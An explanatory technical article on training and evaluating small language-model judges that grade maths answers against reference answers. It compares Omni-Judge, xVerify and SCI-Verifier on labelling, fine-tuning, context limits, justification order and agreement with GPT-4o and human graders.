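*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a safer filter for training a model to judge whether a proposed error in a proof is serious. It drops an example only if all five sampled verdicts match the target label, so examples that the model consistently gets wrong stay in the training set. But this requires labelling every example before filtering, which would have been expensive for 1.3 million responses. A cheaper compromise would be to have a stronger model grade a random sample of the responses on which the small models agree,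 to estimate how often they agree on a wrong verdict.

Disputed items are more informative than easy ones, but their labels are less reliable. Zheng and colleagues prioritised reliability. They collected more than 100,000 responses in five subject areas, had five language models grade them, then removed items with substantial disagreement from the training data. This left 14,000 examples, most of them labelled only by language models. Experts graded 5,000 of the most disputed items, many of which went into the test set.

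CompassVerifier's main training pool lies between these extremes. It consists of items on which the small models disagreed but DeepSeek-V3's verdicts were consistent. For xVerify, Chen and colleagues had people settle the disagreements in the training set, which cost more but let the model train on disputed items.

### Wrong labels

Some of GPT-4o's labels will be wrong. If its error rate on Omni-Judge's training data was 2%, as in the human check of 100 verdicts, about 350 of the 17,618 labels are wrong. Because the check was small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 1,200.

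Chen and colleagues graded everything twice, which catches errors that depend on the wording of the prompt. If each pass had a 2% error rate and the errors were independent, both passes would be wrong on 0.04% of items, or about 15 of the 36,941 original training examples. But GPT-4o probably repeats some of its mistakes whatever the prompt. If half its errors occur under both prompts, roughly 370 examples would get the same wrong verdict twice, and only the human check of harder maths items could catch any of them.

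Two different models are less likely to share mistakes. In the audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, counted a response as correct only if both Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini accepted it. They manually checked 200 accepted responses and found one error, an answer with a missing component, which gives an accuracy of 99.5% (95% confidence interval from about 97% to just under 100%). The check covers only accepted responses, so it does not measure how many correct ones the two models rejected.

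The 87,000 responses that passed are useful for training because they are correct answers that a checker rejected in practice. The most common causes of these rejections were ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared and differences in formatting or in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

Labelling errors may also lean towards accepting wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that most of the disputed responses that reached their annotators were wrong, which they take as a sign that language models accept answers too readily. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from responses on which the graders had disagreed, and errors in unanimous verdicts could follow a different pattern.

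### Equivalent forms and near misses

Equivalent forms teach a judge to accept correct answers that look different from the reference. On their own, they could make the judge too lenient, because it would see many unfamiliar-looking answers marked TRUE. It also needs near misses (wrong answers that closely resemble the reference) to learn which differences matter.

Rewriting a solver's final answer without changing its value, as Chen and colleagues did, can produce both kinds of example, since a correct answer stays correct and a wrong one stays wrong. Slightly altering a correct answer can also produce near misses. *VeRA* (2026) uses this method to test proposed answers to new problems. A GPT-5 judge grades the proposed answer twice and slightly altered versions three times, and the problem passes if at least four of the five verdicts are as expected. The same procedure could supply training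 pairs, although random changes may not resemble the mistakes solvers make.

A problem from xVerify's augmentation prompt shows how one reference answer can become several training items. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest angle, in radians, of a right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, and let $\beta$ be the smallest angle of one with sides 7, 24 and 25. The task is to express $\beta$ in terms of $\alpha$, and the reference answer is $\frac{\pi}{2} - 2\alpha$. The first two rewrites below come from the prompt, and the rest are invented:

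| Final answer in the response | Label | What the item teaches |
|---|---|---|
| pi/2 - 2alpha | TRUE | Plain text can replace LaTeX |
| 0.5 * pi - 2 * alpha | TRUE | A decimal can replace a fraction |
| $(\pi - 4\alpha)/2$ | TRUE | Algebraic rearrangement is acceptable |
| First $\frac{\pi}{2} - \alpha$, then corrected to $\frac{\pi}{2} - 2\alpha$ | TRUE | The last answer counts |
| $\frac{\pi}{2} - \alpha$ | FALSE | A missing factor changes the answer |
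| $2\alpha - \frac{\pi}{2}$ | FALSE | The sign matters |
| $\arcsin(7/25)$ | FALSE | The answer must be in terms of $\alpha$ |
| First $\frac{\pi}{2} - 2\alpha$, then changed to $\frac{\pi}{2} - \alpha$ | FALSE | A withdrawn answer does not count |

A program can check most of these labels by setting $\alpha = \arctan(3/4)$, about 0.6435. The reference answer then equals 0.2838, while the near misses $\frac{\pi}{2} - \alpha$ and $2\alpha - \frac{\pi}{2}$ equal 0.9273 and −0.2838. But $\arcsin(7/25)$ also equals 0.2838. It is incorrect only because the question asks for an expression in $\alpha$, so a numerical check would wrongly accept it.

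The answer $90^\circ - 2\alpha$ is harder to label. A lenient grader would treat 90° as $\frac{\pi}{2}$ and accept the answer, while a strict one would object that $\alpha$ is in radians. The team has to choose a standard and apply it throughout, or leave such answers out. Liu and colleagues wrote rules for many such cases. The rules accept a value in different units if it agrees after conversion, but reject an interval that includes the wrong endpoint, or an unsimplified formula when the question asks for simplification.

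All eight items belong in the same split, since they share a question. Each also needs to be a complete response, because a judge has to find the final answer in pages of working. Replacing only the last line of a correct solution with $\frac{\pi}{2} - \alpha$ would leave working that contradicts the conclusion, and a judge might learn to spot that contradiction instead of comparing the conclusion with the reference answer. Wrong answers from real solvers usually follow from the working before them, so they should make up a good share of the near misses.

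## Fine-tuning the small model and running it

Fine-tuning turns a general-purpose open model into a judge by training it to reproduce the teacher model's reports. Gao and colleagues treated this as ordinary instruction following and trained the model to output GPT-4o's whole report.

### The training objective

The loss adds up how improbable the small model found each token that GPT-4o wrote. Since every report has the same three parts, the loss for one training example splits into three terms:

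$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(a \mid x) - \log p_\theta(v \mid x, a) - \log p_\theta(j \mid x, a, v)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $a$ the extracted answer, $v$ the verdict and $j$ the justification. Each term is a sum over tokens. The fixed headings also contribute, only until the model has memorised them.

The first term trains the judge to find the final answer, and the second trains it to compare that answer with the reference. These are the steps $\varepsilon$ and $\psi$ from the formula for grading, except that the judge still has the problem in its input when it compares the answers.

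The verdict is a very small part of the text. In the example on the *Omni-Judge* model card, the verdict is one word and the justification is 55. Suppose a justification has 65 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 80%, so that together they add 14.5 to the loss. GPT-4o's verdict adds 2.3 if the model gives it a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if the model gives it 90%. Raising the verdict's probability from 10% to 90% therefore lowers the loss by 2.2, slightly less than the 2.4 from raising the probability of each justification token from 80% to 83%.

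With these invented but plausible numbers, imitating GPT-4o's prose slightly better lowers the loss more than getting the verdict right. The loss can fall for some time while the judge gets no better at grading, so a team needs to track agreement on the validation set too. It could also give the verdict extra weight in the loss.

Training also differs from use. In training, the model predicts each token from GPT-4o's preceding text, so the verdict always follows GPT-4o's extracted answer. When it grades a new response, it continues from its own text. If it mistakenly extracts an intermediate result instead of the final answer, it will probably grade that result, because its training data included few examples of recovering from a bad extraction.

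### Training settings

Omni-Judge trains for two epochs (passes through the training set). The second pass helps with examples the model handled poorly the first time, but it also makes the model more likely to memorise individual labels, including the few hundred that are probably wrong. Gao and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt to improve performance. They don't report the learning rate or batch size, so another team could repeat the method but not the exact run.

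Chen and colleagues describe xVerify's training in more detail. They used QLoRA, a method that stores the original model in compressed form, leaves its parameters unchanged and trains small extra matrices alongside them. Where the original model multiplies by a matrix $W$, the fine-tuned one multiplies by

$$W + BA$$

up to a scaling constant, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. The two are narrow. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At the setting used for xVerify, called rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% as many. QLoRA normally stores each number in $W$ in 4 bits instead of 16, so the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 16 GB instead of 64 GB. These savings make it much cheaper to train many judges for comparison.

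| | Omni-Judge | xVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14 models, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters |
| Training examples | 17,618 | 43,204 |
| Epochs | 2 | 1 |
| Examples processed in total | 35,236 | 43,204 |
| Learning rate | Not given | 0.0001 at its peak |
| Parameters trained | Not given | Extra matrices of rank 8 |

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. For xVerify, it rises during the first tenth of training and then falls along a cosine curve. Each graphics processor (GPU) handles one example at a time and accumulates the results of eight before the parameters change. A single GPU would make about 5,400 updates in the one epoch, but Chen and colleagues used several GPU servers, so the real number was smaller.

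Their 14 base models come from five families: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2, GLM-4 and Phi-4. They varied the family because language models used as judges tend to rate responses from their own family more highly, and a recipe tested on only one family might succeed partly because of that bias. They fine-tuned all 14 models with the same settings, which keeps the comparison simple. But a learning rate that suits a model with 7 billion parameters may be wrong for one with 500 million, so some of the differences in results between model sizes could come from the settings.

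### Three base models for Omni-Judge

Gao and colleagues built Omni-Judge on three generations of Llama and tested each version on responses from eight solvers. They measured how often a program could find the verdict in Omni-Judge's report and how often that verdict agreed with GPT-4o's.

| Base model | Reports parsed | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 98.99% | 45.50% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.89% | 89.75% |
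| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.94% | 91.26% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of about 3,570 responses, in which the program could not parse 36 of the Llama-2 judge's reports and two of the Llama-3.1 judge's. All three models learned the format almost perfectly, but the Llama-2 judge did worse than a coin toss on the verdicts. Gao and colleagues conclude that models tend to learn the format first, and that good verdicts also require a base model that either has enough relevant knowledge or can work out from the training examples what to improve. The parse rate is therefore useful for checking the software, but it provides almost no evidence that a judge can grade.

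The Llama-2 judge's results for individual solvers suggest how it failed. A judge that always returned TRUE would agree with GPT-4o whenever GPT-4o accepted an answer, so its agreement would equal the solver's accuracy. Three solvers illustrate the pattern:

| Solver | Expected agreement, always TRUE | Expected agreement, always FALSE | Llama-2 judge's actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-72b-Instruct | 36.20% | 63.80% | 37.28% |
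| o1-preview | 52.55% | 47.45% | 55.03% |
| o1-mini | 60.54% | 39.46% | 63.11% |

For these three solvers, the judge's agreement rises with the solver's accuracy and stays within three points of it, as it would if the judge nearly always said TRUE. Random guessing would have given about 50% agreement for all three. Agreement is also within three points of accuracy for Qwen2.5-MATH-7b-Instruct and NuminaMATH-72B-COT. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Mathstral-7B, agreement is about 12 points above accuracy, so the judge must have rejected some of their wrong answers.

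The exception is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Its accuracy was only 24.16%, but the Llama-2 judge agreed with GPT-4o on 73.63% of its answers, close to the 75.84% that a judge would get by always returning FALSE. Perhaps the judge was reacting to this solver's writing style. All of this is inferred from totals, since the individual verdicts are not public. The accuracies also cover the whole benchmark, while the agreement figures cover about a tenth of it.

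A strong tendency to output TRUE is odd for a model trained on these data, because about 61% of the training labels were probably FALSE. A model that had learned only which verdict was more common would have labelled nearly every answer FALSE. A badly tuned training run is therefore a plausible explanation, as is the weaker base model. The model's small size alone probably doesn't explain it, because Chen and colleagues later trained a usable judge with 500 million parameters.

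Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised agreement by only 1.5 points, or about 54 responses. Agreement rose for all eight solvers, so the gain is probably real, but each model was trained only once, and a second run could have shifted the totals slightly. Anyone building a judge today would start from a newer base model, and the 44-point jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 is a good reason to test several.

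### One response from start to finish

In the example on the *Omni-Judge* model card, the problem is to find the smallest positive integer $n$ that makes $\sqrt{100+\sqrt{n}}+\sqrt{100-\sqrt{n}}$ an integer. The reference answer is 6156, and the student's answer is 9216.

The reference answer is easy to check. Call the sum $k$ and square it:

$$k^2 = 200 + 2\sqrt{10000 - n}$$

As $n$ increases, the right-hand side gets smaller, so the smallest $n$ goes with the largest possible $k$. The sum would be 20 if $n$ were 0, and $n$ has to be positive, so $k$ is at most 19. Rearranging gives

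$$n = 10000 - \left(\frac{k^2-200}{2}\right)^2$$

For $k = 19$ the bracket is 80.5 and $n = 3519.75$, which is not an integer. For $k = 18$ the bracket is 62 and $n = 10000 - 3844 = 6156$. The reference answer is correct, and the sum equals 18.

The student squared the sum correctly but claimed that the smallest $n$ requires the smallest $k$, when it requires the largest. The student tried $k = 15$, which failed, and stopped at $k = 16$. For $k = 16$ the bracket is 28, so $n = 10000 - 784 = 9216$. The response has other errors, including a claim that the sum is greater than 20. Omni-Judge grades the response in three steps.

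1. **Formatting the input.** A short program puts the problem, the reference answer and the student's solution into a fixed template. The template opens by casting the model as an experienced mathematics teacher and gives a shortened version of GPT-4o's instructions. Next comes one worked example, the four-digit-number problem from GPT-4o's prompt, along with its finished report. The new problem follows. The program also writes the first heading of the new report, so the model's first words are the extracted answer.
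2. **Generating the report.** The model uses greedy decoding, which means that it always picks the most probable next token. The same input should therefore give the same report each time, apart from rare differences caused by hardware. The model stops when it produces an end marker or has written 300 tokens.
3. **Parsing the report.** The program looks for the headings and stores the text between them. Here it gets the answer 9216, the verdict FALSE and a three-sentence justification.

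The parser accepts a verdict only if it is TRUE or FALSE in capitals, with nothing else under its heading, and is followed by the heading of the justification. It does not require the closing line, so the parser can still read the verdict if the model reaches the 300-token limit halfway through its justification. A very long extracted answer, such as a long list of functions, could use up the tokens before the justification's heading, and the verdict would then be lost.

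In the model card, a failed parse counts as an error in the judge's prediction, so the agreement figures already include these failures. Sampling several reports may help, according to the card, but it requires turning greedy decoding off, since a second greedy attempt would normally produce the same unusable report.

A team grading a new solver has no teacher's verdict to compare with and must decide how to count judge outputs that fail to parse. Counting a failure as FALSE lowers the solver's score, while leaving the response out changes which problems the score covers. At Llama-3.1's failure rate, the choice would affect two or three of Omni-MATH's 4,428 problems. Failures could be more common on responses unlike those in training, so the number of failures should be reported separately.

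### Long responses and short windows

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, including the instructions, the response and the judge's own report. Llama-3.1-8B has a window of 128,000 tokens, but whoever runs it can set a smaller one to save memory. At 16-bit precision, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter judge take up 16 GB, and a full window needs roughly another 16 GB.

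Ballon and colleagues ran Omni-Judge in LM Studio, a program for running open models on one's own computer, with a window of 4,096 tokens and up to 300 for the report. Omni-Judge's standard instructions and worked example take up roughly 1,000 tokens. If the problem and the reference answer need another 150, the space left for the response is

$$4096 - 300 - 1000 - 150 \approx 2650 \text{ tokens}$$

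That would have been enough for most of Omni-Judge's training data, because most of the original solvers could generate at most 2,048 tokens. Of the five newer solvers that Ballon and colleagues tested, four had limits between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5 had none. Much of what these solvers generate is reasoning, which a service may return separately or not at all, so the text to be graded was probably much shorter than the limits allowed. Some responses may still have been too long for the judge's context window.

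The effect of an overlong input depends on how the software handles it. Omni-Judge's template puts the response last, and the response's final answer is usually near the end.

| What the software does | What the judge loses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the end | The final answer | FALSE for a missing answer, or a verdict on an intermediate result |
| Cuts the beginning | The instructions, then the worked example, the problem and the reference answer | A report in the wrong format, or a verdict with nothing to compare against |
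| Cuts the middle | Mostly the solver's working | Often the correct verdict |
| Refuses the request | Everything | No verdict |

Cutting off the end of a solution is especially harmful because the judge can still write a correctly formatted report. The program parses the report normally, so a correct answer is wrongly rejected and the error looks like any other rejection. Solvers that write long solutions would lose the most marks.

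Ballon and colleagues do not say how their software handled overlong inputs, but their results suggest that the window did not often cut off GPT-5's final answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of GPT-5's answers on which Omni-Judge and a stronger judge disagreed, and they attributed only two of Omni-Judge's errors to extracting the wrong answer. That number should have been much higher if final answers had often been cut off. The sample does not cover the other four solvers, whose responses may have been longer.

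xVerify has the same problem in a different form, because its 14 versions inherit different windows. The three built on Gemma 2 can process 8,000 tokens, the one built on Phi-4 can process 16,000, and the other ten 128,000. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept some very long responses in their data, including some of more than 6,000 characters. That is only about 2,000 tokens, though, and a solver that prints all its reasoning can easily exceed 8,000.

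The simplest precaution is to count the tokens in each formatted input before grading and set the window to fit the longest. If memory is too limited for this, removing the solver's reasoning and keeping the closing solution is safer than letting the software cut the input at an arbitrary point. Keeping only the last 2,000 tokens is cruder, because it usually preserves the final answer but can lose a definition the answer depends on, such as the meaning of $c$ in "$f(x) = cx$".

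Training needs the same check because the teacher's report comes at the end of each training example. Software that trims long examples from the end deletes the text the judge is supposed to learn, most often for the longest responses.

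## What the written reasons do

Omni-Judge gives a reason for every verdict. It writes the reason after the verdict, although the reason reads like an account of how the model decided.

### The verdict comes first

The probability of Omni-Judge's verdict $v$ is $p(v \mid x, a)$, as in the training loss. It depends on the input $x$ and the extracted answer $a$ but not on the justification. Someone who needs only scores can therefore stop the model after it writes the justification's heading, which the parser looks for, and get the same verdicts with much less output.

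Because the verdict comes before the reasons, the model has to work out internally whether two answers are equivalent before it writes TRUE or FALSE. That is easy when the answers are 9216 and 6156, but it could be difficult when the comparison takes several steps of algebra.

GPT-4o also gave its verdict before its reasons in the training reports, so Omni-Judge learned to explain verdicts that had already been written. After FALSE, those reports describe a difference or a mistake, which was usually real because GPT-4o was usually right. If Omni-Judge writes FALSE in error, the most probable continuation is still a description of a mistake. It will probably explain a verdict it gave a 51% probability as firmly as one it gave 99%.

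Training on the justifications can still affect the verdicts, because the same parameters produce both. To predict GPT-4o's explanation that a student counted only some of the four-digit numbers, the model has to represent how 216 differs from 432, which may help it compare other answers. The training could also make verdicts worse, because much of the loss depends on how closely the model imitates GPT-4o's style.

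### A rejection with an invented mistake

Ballon and colleagues examined cases in which Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, a stronger judge, gave different verdicts on GPT-5's answers. In one problem, a conical flask holds water that is 1 inch deep when the flask stands on its base and 2 inches deep when it is upside down. The task is to find the height $h$ of the cone.

Upside down, the water fills a cone of height 2. With the flask on its base, the empty part is a cone of height $h-1$. The volumes of similar cones are proportional to the cubes of their heights, so

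$$h^3 - (h-1)^3 = 2^3, \qquad 3h^2 - 3h - 7 = 0, \qquad h = \frac{3+\sqrt{93}}{6} \approx 2.107$$

GPT-5's answer equals the reference answer, $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{93}}{6}$, once $\frac{1}{2}$ is written as $\frac{3}{6}$. Omni-Judge returned FALSE and attributed the discrepancy to "a mistake in handling the formula or equations". But GPT-5's visible response was 24 tokens long and contained only the final answer, so there were no equations in which Omni-Judge could have found a mistake.

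The worked example in Omni-Judge's prompt may have encouraged this, because its report also explains what a student did wrong. That explanation is specific, but the justification for the flask problem mentions similar triangles without identifying a faulty step or giving the difference between the two answers. A person checking rejections could treat such vagueness as a warning sign and evaluate both expressions on a calculator.

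### An acceptance for a bad reason

Another problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ such that $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The reference answer lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all the positive integer pairs satisfying

$$m^2 + n^2 = 5(mn - 1)$$

and gave a rule for generating them. For a fixed $n$, this is a quadratic equation in $m$ whose two roots add up to $5n$, so if $m$ is a solution, $5n - m$ is one too. Starting from 1 and 2, the rule gives 1, 2, 9, 43 and so on, and starting from 1 and 3 it gives 1, 3, 14, 67 and so on. Any two neighbours form a solution, in either order.

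The reference answer is incomplete because it omits the pair (9, 2), for which $mn - 1$ is 17 and $m^2 + n^2$ is 85, or 5 × 17. The solution stored with the problem proves that a pair with the smallest possible sum must contain a 1, then gives these smallest pairs as the full list.

Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's answer, which is mathematically correct. Its justification was that the four reference pairs are among the pairs GPT-5's equation generates, so the two answers have the same meaning. This doesn't follow, because a set can contain those four pairs and many others. By the same argument, "all pairs of positive integers" would be correct, although (2, 2) fails because 3 does not divide 8.

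GPT-5 mini returned FALSE because GPT-5's answer includes pairs missing from the reference answer, such as (2, 9). That verdict was right under GPT-5 mini's instructions, which were to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge's standard instructions include the same rule, so it reached the mathematically correct verdict by failing to follow them.

GPT-5 mini's reason is more useful than Omni-Judge's for auditing a benchmark, despite the verdict. It gives a pair that a person can test in seconds, and the test shows that the reference answer is wrong. Omni-Judge's reason is only a hint that the judge may accept answers that are too broad, because the model wrote it after the verdict and may have accepted the answer on other grounds.

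The two cases show that a bad justification can accompany either verdict, so an auditor who reads only the reasons for rejections would miss cases like the second one. Ballon and colleagues chose both as illustrations from a set of disagreements, so the cases do not show how often Omni-Judge's justifications are wrong.

### Letting GPT-4o reason first

GPT-5 mini wrote its reasoning before its verdict. In the flask problem, it rewrote $\frac{1}{2}$ as $\frac{3}{6}$, added the fractions, then declared the answers equal. With the reasoning $r$ placed first, the verdict's probability becomes $p(v \mid x, a, r)$, so the verdict can depend on each step. Correct steps help, but a wrong step can lead to a wrong verdict. GPT-5 mini is also a much stronger model than Omni-Judge, so the contrast between them does not show that the order of reasoning and verdict made the difference.

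Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having GPT-4o grade xVerify's two human-labelled evaluation sets with two nearly identical prompts, one for a verdict alone and the other for step-by-step reasoning followed by a verdict.

| | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, all questions | 96.39% | 96.95% |
| Test set, maths | 95.80% | 95.88% |
| Generalisation set, all questions | 96.18% | 95.92% |
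| Generalisation set, maths | 94.76% | 94.71% |

Reasoning added about 34 correct verdicts out of 6,122 on the test set and lost about 17 out of 6,468 on the generalisation set, at roughly one and a half times the cost. The improvement on the test set came mostly from questions other than maths, especially classification, where accuracy rose from 97.43% to 99.38%. On maths the effect was close to zero, with a difference of one answer out of 1,948 on the generalisation set.

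These results suggest that reasoning helps GPT-4o too little to be worth using on typical maths answers. GPT-4o was already right about 95% of the time without it, and many of the items were easy, so the average can hide a benefit on the few answers that are hard to compare.

### Quick and reasoned verdicts from small models

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned as judges. Each judge received the question, the reference answer or worked solution, and a response from one of two solvers. For a quick verdict, the prompt asked for a single word and the judge could write at most 10 tokens. For a reasoned verdict, it could write up to 8,192 tokens before its conclusion. Three models always reason at length and could not give quick verdicts, which left 13 for comparing the two kinds of verdict.

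Quick verdicts were more accurate on maths for eight of the 13 judges. The table averages the results for six judges over three maths benchmarks: GSM8K, a harder variant called GSM-Plus, and MATH.

| Judge | Quick verdict | Reasoned verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | 94.1% |
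| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9% | 93.3% |

The five judges that gained from reasoning all have 3 billion parameters or fewer. Every larger judge did better without it, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Omni-Judge is built on. Qwen2.5-3B, though small, also got worse with reasoning, losing almost 12 points on MATH.

Laddha and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning adds little when grading means matching a number or symbol. On questions about everyday situations and language, reasoning helped eight of the 13 judges. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71% to 95% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

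Two features of the study may exaggerate the advantage of quick verdicts on maths. The correct labels come from a program that extracts and compares answers, and it can miss unusual equivalent forms. If a judge accepts such a form after reasoning about it, the study counts that as an error. The two settings also use different prompts, and the prompt for quick verdicts tells the judge to focus only on the final answer. A judge reasoning through the whole response could reject a correct answer because of a flaw in the working.

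Reasoning also made some judges more sensitive to instructions to be strict. When Laddha and colleagues added such an instruction to the system prompt, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B across all eight benchmarks fell by 0.1 points for quick verdicts and 5.4 points for reasoned ones. Phi-4-mini's reasoned verdicts lost 11.9 points, which they attribute to the model second-guessing correct answers. A prompt telling the judge to be lenient affected Llama-3.1-8B's quick verdicts more. It lowered their accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 2.4 points for reasoned verdicts.

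### Training a judge to reason briefly

Zheng and colleagues presented SCI-Verifier, a judge trained to reason before it gives a verdict, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its two versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, are built on Qwen3 base models. It grades answers in maths, physics, chemistry, biology and general science.

Its training has two stages. First, larger models wrote out their reasoning about graded examples, and Zheng and colleagues kept only short, useful traces for fine-tuning. From models that reason at length, they kept just the closing summary. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes several reports on the same response and each report gets a reward

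$$R = R_{\text{align}} + P_{\text{overlong}}$$

The first term of the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the label. The second is zero up to a set report length, then becomes steadily more negative, and beyond a further limit rules the report out. Training makes a report more probable if its reward is above the average for reports on the same response, and less probable if it is below. The model learns nothing when every report gets the same reward, so the method filters out examples that are too easy. The training data also has a balance of right and wrong answers.

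They tested the result on SCI-VerifyBench, which has 500 items per subject: 350 real responses and 150 rewritten answers that test whether a judge recognises equivalent forms. Its maths questions come from Omni-MATH. The benchmark is weighted towards disputed items, so it is much harder than an ordinary sample of responses. The token counts below are averages over all five subjects.

| Judge | Accuracy on maths | Tokens written per item |
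|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 72.8% | 1 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 76.0% | 162 |
| Qwen3-8B, not trained as a judge | 75.0% | 1,033 |
| Qwen3-235B, not trained as a judge | 76.4% | 4,601 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 385 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6% | 491 |

With 500 items, each accuracy has a margin of error of three to four points. SCI-Verifier's lead over the other open judges is much larger than that, but its lead over GPT-5 is less certain. SCI-Verifier also had an advantage because its training data was built the same way as the test. On two benchmarks made by other teams, SCI-Verifier scored 93.0% and 90.3%, while GPT-5 scored 91.8% and 90.4%.

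Longer reasoning does not by itself produce better verdicts. Qwen3-235B wrote nine times as much as SCI-Verifier-8B and was 11 points less accurate. Zheng and colleagues also trained on complete reasoning traces instead of short ones, which made the reports much longer but the verdicts no more accurate. They conclude that comparing answers needs concise reasoning from a few fixed angles.

Training may also make a reasoning judge less dependent on its prompt. SCI-Verifier-8B's accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, one of the two outside benchmarks, fell by 0.6 points when Zheng and colleagues replaced its usual prompt with one adapted from xVerify, compared with a drop of 7.2 points for CompassVerifier-7B.

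These findings fit the results from GPT-4o and *SLMJury* if the benefit of reasoning depends on the answers being compared. Most GSM8K responses end in a plain number that a judge can easily match. Many SCI-VerifyBench answers need factoring or another transformation before they look alike. A team could therefore use quick verdicts by default and reserve reasoning for difficult pairs, though it would need a reliable way to identify them. At 491 tokens per item, reasoning about all 4,428 Omni-MATH problems would take about 2.2 million output tokens for each solver.

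### Would Omni-Judge be better without its justifications?

In the most relevant experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained judges on the same data with and without reasoning before the verdict. Removing the reasoning made the judge faster but substantially less accurate. This supports putting the reasoning first when grading difficult scientific answers, but it does not test Omni-Judge's design, in which the explanation comes last.

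xVerify shows that a small judge can do without justifications altogether. Chen and colleagues trained their models to output only the verdict, and the version with the same base model as Omni-Judge graded 95.97% of the maths answers in the test set correctly. That figure can't be compared directly with Omni-Judge's 91.26% agreement with GPT-4o, because the two judges had different training data and graded different problems.

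The comparison of three Llama versions by Gao and colleagues changes the base model and keeps the report format, so it does not isolate the effect of the justifications either. A direct test would train the same base model on the same 17,618 responses in three ways:

| Training output | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Answer, verdict | The baseline |
| Answer, verdict, justification | Whether learning to explain improves verdicts |
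| Answer, reasoning, verdict | Whether reasoning first improves them further |

The first two versions need no new labels, since a program can delete the justifications from GPT-4o's reports. For the third, GPT-4o would have to grade the responses again and work through each comparison before stating a conclusion. Moving the existing justifications ahead of the verdicts would not work, because they often begin with the decision. The one in the four-digit-number example begins "The student's answer of 216 is incorrect". A judge trained on that text would still have to decide within the first few words, before doing any reasoning.

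## Measuring agreement with GPT-4o and with people

Gao and colleagues evaluated Omni-Judge by comparing its verdicts with GPT-4o's on problems outside the training set and with human verdicts on 100 responses. They also checked whether Omni-Judge ranked solvers in the same order as GPT-4o did.

### Agreement for each solver

The comparison with GPT-4o covers eight solvers, five of which also supplied Omni-Judge's training data. Overall, Omni-Judge gave the same verdict as GPT-4o on 91.26% of answers. The table lists the solvers from least to most accurate. Its fourth column shows how often a grader would agree with GPT-4o if it returned FALSE for every answer.

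| Solver | Supplied training data | Solver's accuracy | Agreement, always FALSE | Agreement, Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | No | 19.13% | 80.87% | 95.79% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Yes | 24.16% | 75.84% | 82.19% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Yes | 25.78% | 74.22% | 94.01% |
| NuminaMATH-72B-COT | No | 28.45% | 71.55% | 90.44% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7b-Instruct | Yes | 33.22% | 66.78% | 90.69% |
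| Qwen2.5-MATH-72b-Instruct | No | 36.20% | 63.80% | 93.30% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 52.55% | 47.45% | 91.28% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 60.54% | 39.46% | 91.78% |

The always-FALSE column is an estimate because the accuracies are GPT-4o's scores for each solver on the full benchmark, while the agreement figures cover only about a tenth of it.

The published percentages are consistent with 421 answers from Llama-3.1-70B and between 447 and 451 from each of the other seven solvers, for a total of 3,569. By these counts, the five solvers that supplied training data contributed 2,220 answers, the same number as in the test set on the *Omni-Judge* model card. Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o on 2,000 of those, or 90.1%. The overall figure is a percentage point higher because it includes the other three solvers.

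With about 450 answers per solver, each agreement figure has a margin of error of two to four points, so most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. The exception is Llama-3.1-70B, which accounts for 12% of the answers but 24% of the disagreements (75 of 312). The overall figure is also less certain than 3,569 answers would suggest, because all eight solvers answered roughly the same 450 problems, and one reference answer that is hard to interpret can cause several disagreements.

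### Familiar and unfamiliar solvers

Agreement averages 90.0% for the five solvers that supplied training data and 93.2% for the three that did not. It would be odd if Omni-Judge really graded unfamiliar solvers better, and there are two other possible explanations in the table.

The unfamiliar solvers are weaker, averaging 28% accuracy compared with 39% for the familiar ones. A weak solver's answers are easier to grade because most of them are wrong. A judge that always returned FALSE would agree with GPT-4o on about 81% of Mathstral's answers. It would agree on 72% across the three unfamiliar solvers, compared with 61% across the familiar ones.

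The other explanation is that Llama-3.1-70B lowers the familiar group's average. Without it, the remaining four models average 91.9%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.3.

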